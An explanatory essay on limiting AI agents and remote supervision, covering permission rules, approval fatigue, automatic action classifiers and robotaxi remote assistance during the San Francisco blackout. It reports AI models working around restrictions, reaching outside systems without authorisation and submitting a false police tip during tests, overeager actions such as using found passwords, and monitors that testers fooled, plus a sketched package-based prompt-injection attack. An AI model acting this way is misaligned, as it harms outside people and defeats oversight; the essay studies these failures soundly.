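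A limit like Progent's depends on a clear statement of what the agent is supposed to do, and users often don't give one. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. A user may specify the action and its details, specify only the action and leave the details to a document, or tell the agent to follow whatever instructions the document contains. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. An assistant told to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is therefore the most exposed to attack and the hardest to restrict in advance, because its proper actions depend on text that strangers wrote.

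The benefit of a protective design also depends on the model inside it. In July 2026 a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On those numbers, a firm using Anthropic's models would gain much less from a design like CaMeL than one using GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic commissioned the test, and the testers did not adapt the attacks to each model. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a determined attacker would succeed more often.

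### Why users widen the limits

Except for CaMeL's rules, these limits mostly restrict the form of an action: which tool, which folder, which address, how many times. But whether an action does harm usually depends on its context. The same delete command can clear temporary files or destroy a customer's records. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. A rule that looks only at the command must either block the routine uses along with the harmful ones or allow both.

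A longer list of exceptions helps only up to a point. If an agent runs 5,000 commands during a week-long job and the list covers 99% of them, it still stops 50 times, and the first stop may come just after the user has gone to bed. The user's quickest fix is one very broad rule, such as permission to run any Python program. An agent can do almost anything with a Python program, so this rule leaves it with almost no limits.

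Many users of Claude Code have taken that route. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have nearly equivalent rules for Python or similar languages, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. They are probably shares of all active users, since they add up to almost 49.5%, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

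62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures include any users who were working in a sandbox, where bypassing the prompts can be sensible.

It is often rational for a developer to widen a limit. The developer avoids interruptions now, while an accident may never happen, and if one does, much of the loss may fall on the employer or its customers. A firm should therefore judge a limit by how much protection remains after people have adjusted it. A strict limit that would prevent 90% of harmful actions prevents only 67.5% if users switch it off in a quarter of sessions and those sessions are as risky as the rest. A milder limit that prevents 75% would do better if everyone left it on.

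Employers can lock the settings, but then administrators must handle every request for an exception. While it is on, Anthropic's auto mode suspends the broadest user-written rules, keeps narrow ones such as permission to run a code formatter, and sends the remaining risky commands to an automatic classifier. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

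### Restricting internet access

Internet access is the hardest of these permissions to limit narrowly, because an agent that can use the web can affect people who never agreed to deal with it. Removing access protects them, but it also prevents the agent from looking up current information or working on live websites. Anthropic has had trouble both with keeping its models offline and with letting them online.

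Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Nobody noticed that the limit on internet access existed only in the instructions.

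To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, without finding anything else as serious. A firm that relies on isolation has to pay to check that the isolation is in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, announced in August 2026, that monitors tests. If a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

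Other tests gave models internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 access in a test that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

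Anthropic also gave Claude live access in some of its own evaluations, to grade it on real-world tasks. On October 9, 2026, the company disclosed what had gone wrong. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required an access token or a fee, and getting round limits on Claude's web-fetching tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

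Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of the tip almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never gone to investigators. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The company is changing the model's training to make this less likely.

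Anthropic benefited from realistic tests, but the harm fell on the police force and the agencies, which had to deal with the consequences of tests they had not agreed to. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. The suspension is easy to enforce and protects outsiders from these tests, but it stops Anthropic from testing Claude on the live web, where customers use it. Testing on copies of websites can partly make up for this, but a model may behave differently on a copy, so a problem that a live test would have caught may first appear when a customer uses the model.

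The monitoring software is meant to replace the blanket ban with a narrower limit. It blocked every case Anthropic described, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic knew about those cases when it tested the software. Rijo points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Even if the software had blocked all of thirty independent cases, it could still be missing up to 10% of such actions.

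## Approving actions one by one

An action limit can't distinguish a routine delete command from a disastrous one, so many coding agents leave that judgment to the user. They ask for approval before taking an action that could do damage. Each answer takes only a few seconds, but a long task can produce hundreds of prompts, and after a while people stop reading them properly. Researchers call this *approval fatigue*.

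### From prompt to effect

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. In manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent reads the code without asking and then proposes a command, such as one that installs a missing library. Before running it, the program shows the command to the developer, who can allow it once, tell the program not to ask about such commands again, or refuse. If the command is allowed, the agent reads its output before proposing the next step. Otherwise, the agent has to find another way. The work waits for each answer, which may take ten seconds if the developer is at the keyboard or an hour if they are at lunch.

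To answer an approval prompt well, a developer has to work out what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which can reveal very little. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). People report the cases that go wrong, so these numbers don't show how often a prompt prevents damage.

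### How people answer

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. It argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because such laws would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

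The interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. Of those developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Automatic approval also lets an agent do more in each turn. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, experienced users interrupt slightly less often per action.

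Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. These rates don't prove carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The gap partly reflects preferences about how to do the work, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the rejections show that people push back when they have something they can judge.

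In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which is not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of this may be sensible, since a familiar command may need only a glance, but 21% of developers often approved the reading of passwords or other sensitive files this way.

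### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

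Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Using both together would have stopped only 89.6%, because testers refused so few of the commands the check missed.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, this decline raises the harm at which a human check pays for itself from about $980 to about $3,300. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Part of the decline may reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click through prompts quickly get there sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

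If attention does decline, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result by modelling a reviewer who tires. A rough calculation with the experiment's figures illustrates it. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first fifty prompts and 5% after that. Asking about every action gives an 11% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Now suppose a filter picks out ten actions to ask about, and these include the dangerous one 89% of the time. The chance rises to about 15% because the reviewer is still fresh, and the reviewer reads only a tenth as many prompts. Letting the filter block actions without asking would work far better than either approach, provided it doesn't block too much harmless work.

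### Trading one error for another

Claude Code's automatic check is designed to limit those false stops by judging doubtful actions twice. A model that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage outside the project folder. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again in a second stage and reasons carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

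Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

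The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch any that the first missed. It prevents 810 false stops for every 10,000 harmless actions, but lets through about ten more of every 100 overeager actions.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. If one action in a thousand is overeager, the second stage prevents nearly 780 false stops for each additional overeager action it lets through. If a false stop costs ten cents, that saves about $78, so the first stage alone would be the better choice whenever an overeager action does more damage than that.

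But frequent false stops can leave the agent waiting for a person. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. If a stop that leaves the agent waiting for a person costs $10, the second stage is worth having unless an overeager action does more than about $7,800 of damage. A firm could reasonably use only the strict first stage for an agent that works on its live database and both stages for everything else.

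The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is consistent with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

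The classifier also has less information than a person might. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the agent's tools return. As a result, the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach it. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

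OpenAI built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 prompts, which would have taken two hours at ten seconds each.

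The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions, so it let through about one in ten. It also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, but that figure measures convenience more than safety, because tired users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

### More output, or keener users?

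Fewer interruptions should raise output, but the 25% rise in pull requests among business customers who adopted auto mode isn't a reliable measure of the effect. Anthropic gives no study design for the figure. In its February study, experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, and they probably produce more anyway. If adopters would have shipped 15% more pull requests without auto mode, it added only about 9%. Pull requests can also increase because people split their work into smaller pieces.

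Some of the effect is probably real. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can work overnight, and the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that finish their work by morning. The change of default in August 2026 offers a better test than comparing volunteers with everyone else. On some plans, people who had never chosen a setting moved to auto mode regardless of their interest in it, while large business customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove much of the selection bias, although the groups differ in other ways.

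### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and decided which commands counted as dangerous, and the 89% depends heavily on that choice. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files without being told exactly which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's intent. More than a third of the agent's changes were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those that went beyond the user's intent and stopped 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

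Another objection is that the testers were not guarding their own code. A developer whose mistake could destroy an employer's database might read more carefully. How much more is unknown, but people can do better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

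These participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and unwanted actions came up often enough to keep people alert. Yet in the earlier cost example, even a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions breaks even only at about $280 per harmful action, compared with $2.70 for the automatic check. People can also fail to act on a good warning. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions.

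Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions are more often flagged for minor reasons, a smaller share of them will contain serious harm even if the overall risk is the same.

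The day after Anthropic published its results, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In the Trajectory Labs tests, none of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. A new kind of attack could still work, though.

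In one attack that Willison suggests, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool is malicious. Every command looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent the resulting theft. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm.

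In March, Anthropic described the classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and it advises users to review such changes themselves. Its own experiment found that people catch little, but a person reviewing two changes to a live database is in a different position from one answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. If a careful reviewer caught 60% of what the automatic check missed, the extra review would pay for itself when a harmful action costs more than about $2,500, and losing a production database can easily cost more than that.

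### Fewer, larger decisions

People could review actions more carefully if the software asked them to approve only those that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking about only those would cut a thousand prompts to eight. A person could spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes, whereas spending ten seconds on each of the thousand would take nearly three hours. The estimate comes from a model's classification of individual actions, and the saving depends on the software correctly identifying which actions are irreversible.

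Another option is to have the user approve a plan before the work starts. A developer can more easily judge whether an agent should delete old test files than whether each of forty delete commands is correct. But approving a plan does little good if the agent later departs from it or the plan leaves out something important.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such omissions by giving Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code the same 128 ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. The products' automatic checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The check approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files.

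Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying what the agent could change, for example only the user's own files in one environment. When the checks ran again on the same actions, they missed 8% to 26% of those that went too far and stopped 2% to 3% of the permitted ones, down from between 10% and 42%. A clearer request reduced both kinds of error, whereas the second stage of Anthropic's classifier reduces one but increases the other. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help.

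The agents also behaved better when they had the extra sentence from the start. In 384 new runs, none of them proposed an action that went too far. Claude Code left everything exactly as it should be in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The extra sentence added almost no time. Real users will benefit less, because Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and people often don't think of a rule until an agent has broken it.

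Setting rules in advance also fails if people use the rules to postpone decisions. A third group in Yan's experiment set general rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all unwanted actions, fewer than the people who reviewed each action individually, but felt just as much in control.

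Approval prompts have to show people what they are agreeing to, even when the prompts are few and well chosen. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without scrutiny, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. Under this advice, a prompt for the PocketOS deletion would have named the live database and all its backups, and warned that nobody could restore them from within the system.

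## One person supervising many machines

Answering prompts from a single agent can take up most of a developer's attention. A robotaxi company, which runs taxis with no driver, needs each worker to supervise many cars, because it saves nothing if it pays someone to watch each car all day. Software does the driving, and the car contacts a person only when it meets something unclear, so one worker can look after dozens of cars.

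### How a car gets help

Suppose a removal van is blocking a robotaxi's lane. The car stops and asks a support centre for help, sending its camera images and perhaps a proposed route. A worker approves the route or suggests another, such as going round the van in the opposite lane. The car's software checks the suggestion against its sensor data, then follows it, delays it until a cyclist has passed, or rejects it.

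Remote assistance lets one person supervise many vehicles, and seven American companies described their versions of it to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its workers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. According to Waymo's reply, an exchange usually lasts seconds, and the worker then returns to a shared pool. Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers.

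In *remote driving*, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link, so delay matters much more. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Signals between Waymo's cars and its workers in the Philippines take about 250 milliseconds each way. This delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs advice about a van. Tesla lets its workers drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, so that a stuck car doesn't have to wait for a field crew.

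A *safety monitor* sits in the car, watches the road and can take over at once. This saves no labour because every car needs its own monitor. But a monitor can catch a mistake that the software has not detected and for which the car would not request a remote assistant's help.

### What the ratio saves

At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, labor for each car costs $25 an hour with one worker per car, $2.50 with ten cars per worker, and 63 cents with forty. Going from one car per worker to ten saves 90% of the driver's wage, while going from ten to forty saves less than $2 an hour more.

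Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only useful staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so if a moving car averages 15 miles an hour, only about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Waymo treats the exact ratio as a trade secret, and the other six companies gave no staff numbers in their letters. All seven refused to tell Markey how often their workers intervene. Longport reports that Wang Haojun of Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, considers the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to operating at scale.

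Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of remote assistance per ride. With seventy people on duty at all times, agents work 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes for each of the company's 400,000 weekly rides. At $25 an hour, that costs 74 cents per ride, and probably less in practice because half of the agents are in the Philippines. The fleet drives about ten miles per ride. At 15 miles an hour, a human driver would need 40 minutes to cover that distance and would cost nearly $17 at the same hourly rate.

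Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed, according to International Energy Agency findings cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). The agency also found that a driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. Robotaxi companies save on drivers but spend part of the savings on expensive hardware, extra maintenance and control centres.

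Robotaxi services also employ people other than remote assistants. In a 2024 paper in *Transport Policy*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston estimated that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24% to 43% of them. Their model drew on observations of commercial services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. If remote assistance takes only about 4% as much time as driving, based on Waymo's figures, most of the remaining work must be in cleaning, repairs, customer support and field crews. This comparison is rough because the model depends on its own assumptions about staffing.

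A follow-up by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston in *Systems Engineering* (2026) explains how automation divides some of a taxi driver's tasks among several roles, combines others into a new job, and creates further jobs supporting the software. The saving therefore depends on the number of cars per worker, counting workers of every kind. Remote assistants are the workers a company can most easily spread across more cars.

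Assigning more cars to each worker also has a cost, because cars may wait longer for an answer. In the 2024 model, a robotaxi's competitiveness depended most on how much of the day it was in use and how many miles it drove in a year, and waiting reduces both. Going from 40 cars per worker to 20 adds 63 cents per car-hour. If a working car earns $20 an hour, the extra worker covers that cost by saving each car about two minutes of waiting per hour.

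### When requests outrun the workers

In a simple example, one worker supports 40 cars and needs a minute for each request. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, so 20 requests arrive per hour and the worker is busy a third of the time. A car waits less than half a minute on average before the worker starts on its request.

Now suppose something unusual happens across the city and each car sends five requests an hour. The worker receives 200 requests an hour and answers 60, so the backlog starts to grow by 140 an hour. If cars stand still while they wait, about 16 of the 40 are stuck after ten minutes. The growth then slows, because a stopped car meets no new problems. The backlog levels off when 12 cars are moving, since they send 60 requests an hour, which the worker can answer. The other 28 cars block the road, and each waits nearly half an hour for an answer.

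Better software can make this problem worse if the company responds by assigning more cars to each worker. Suppose a car needs help only once in ten hours, and the company gives the worker 200 cars. The worker is still busy a third of the time, so nothing looks wrong. But if the same emergency produces five requests per car each hour, the worker can still keep only 12 cars moving, and 188 are stuck instead of 28. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and that its staffing will change accordingly.

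Sharing workers across a large fleet smooths out ordinary fluctuations in demand for help, because cars in different places seldom need it at the same moment. Sharing helps much less when one event causes the same problem for hundreds of cars.

The company could keep four workers on duty for every 40 cars, enough to answer 240 requests an hour. Preparing this way for an emergency that may come once a year would cost an extra $1.88 per car-hour, or about $25 million a year for 3,000 cars working twelve hours a day. It is cheaper to take cars off the road when requests pile up. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

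### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer.

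Waymo reports no notable trouble at unlit traffic signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited for confirmation at unlit intersections, which added to the congestion. Fortune reported that others stopped in the middle of intersections and drivers had to swerve around them.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how this affected other people. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between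 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to record many others.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back. Mayor Daniel Lurie also phoned the company's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The roads did not clear at once, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Service resumed the next day.

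During the outage, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in the affected area. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, since traffic was bad everywhere.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. That average is respectable, but it covers a whole day and does not show what happened in the hour when the queue formed, and a single badly placed car can block an ambulance.

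Waymo did not obviously have too few people. If 70 agents were on duty that evening, as in February, they could have answered 7,000 one-minute requests in an hour and 40 minutes. Perhaps the requests came in a short burst or took much longer than a minute. Waymo also sends each request only to agents certified for that type, so the number eligible may have been far below 70. Nobody outside the company can tell without the request logs.

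### What the critics wanted and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

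The lost revenue would have been small. Waymo's cars average about 0.8 rides an hour, so stopping all 829 at 5 p.m. instead of 5:55 would have meant about 600 fewer rides, or $12,000 at $20 each, and perhaps twice that on a Saturday evening. But local trains were also running a reduced service, so some people would have had no easy way home. Stopping bookings also doesn't move a car that has already stopped in front of an ambulance.

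In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the queue may have failed because the company lost its wireless connections or because the cars rejected every suggestion the agents made. Another possible cause, which he has seen elsewhere in the industry, is that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the agents may have needed to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each car as independent cannot work out that order.

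Smith also questions whether such a car is at level 4, since it may not reach a safe state without help. If it pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. He adds that firefighters and police who deal with stranded cars are in effect subsidising the companies. The backlog therefore harmed people outside the companies as well.

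Waymo's main response was to require less human confirmation. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now sends cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic signals have lost power. In March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regionwide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

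The change makes sense if the cars seldom need the confirmation. The break-even calculation treated the cost of a check, *c*, as fixed, but in a queue it grows with the number of cars already waiting. A check that takes a few seconds on an ordinary night can take half an hour in a blackout, and much of that delay falls on the people stuck behind. Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it has given up. The new arrangement also replaces many judgments about single junctions with one decision to mark a region as blacked out, and a mistake in that decision would affect every car there.

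Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that companies with large fleets should have to show they can handle large-scale failures before they get a permit (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, carried by Insurance Journal). Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophes. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which would be harder to handle than a blackout because it could cut the connection to remote agents while increasing demand for them.

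### Why rare interventions go badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must still watch the system and take over when it fails, and both tasks are harder than they look.

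People are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by wartime radar operators who were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who supervise coding agents probably develop approval fatigue for a similar reason.

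Taking over from an automatic process requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring such a process may no longer be experienced at running it. The operator also needs time to work out what the process has been doing, and automatic systems tend to fail when there is little time. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that counts only the hours its workers spend helping cars will underestimate the cost of keeping them able to help.

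Remote assistance avoids part of this problem. Waymo's cars alert its agents, so the agents don't have to watch and wait for something to go wrong. That suits human attention much better than watching Mackworth's dial. But it works only when the software detects that it needs help, and the agent then has to judge an unfamiliar street within seconds.

A car that asks for help can still get a wrong answer. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice, but in this case the car's software did not.

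The requests that remote agents handle also change as the software improves. At the robotaxi company Motional, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. The easy requests disappear first, so agents lose the practice those requests gave them. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour. Nobody has used it outside training, so the first agent who needs it will have no experience using it in real traffic.

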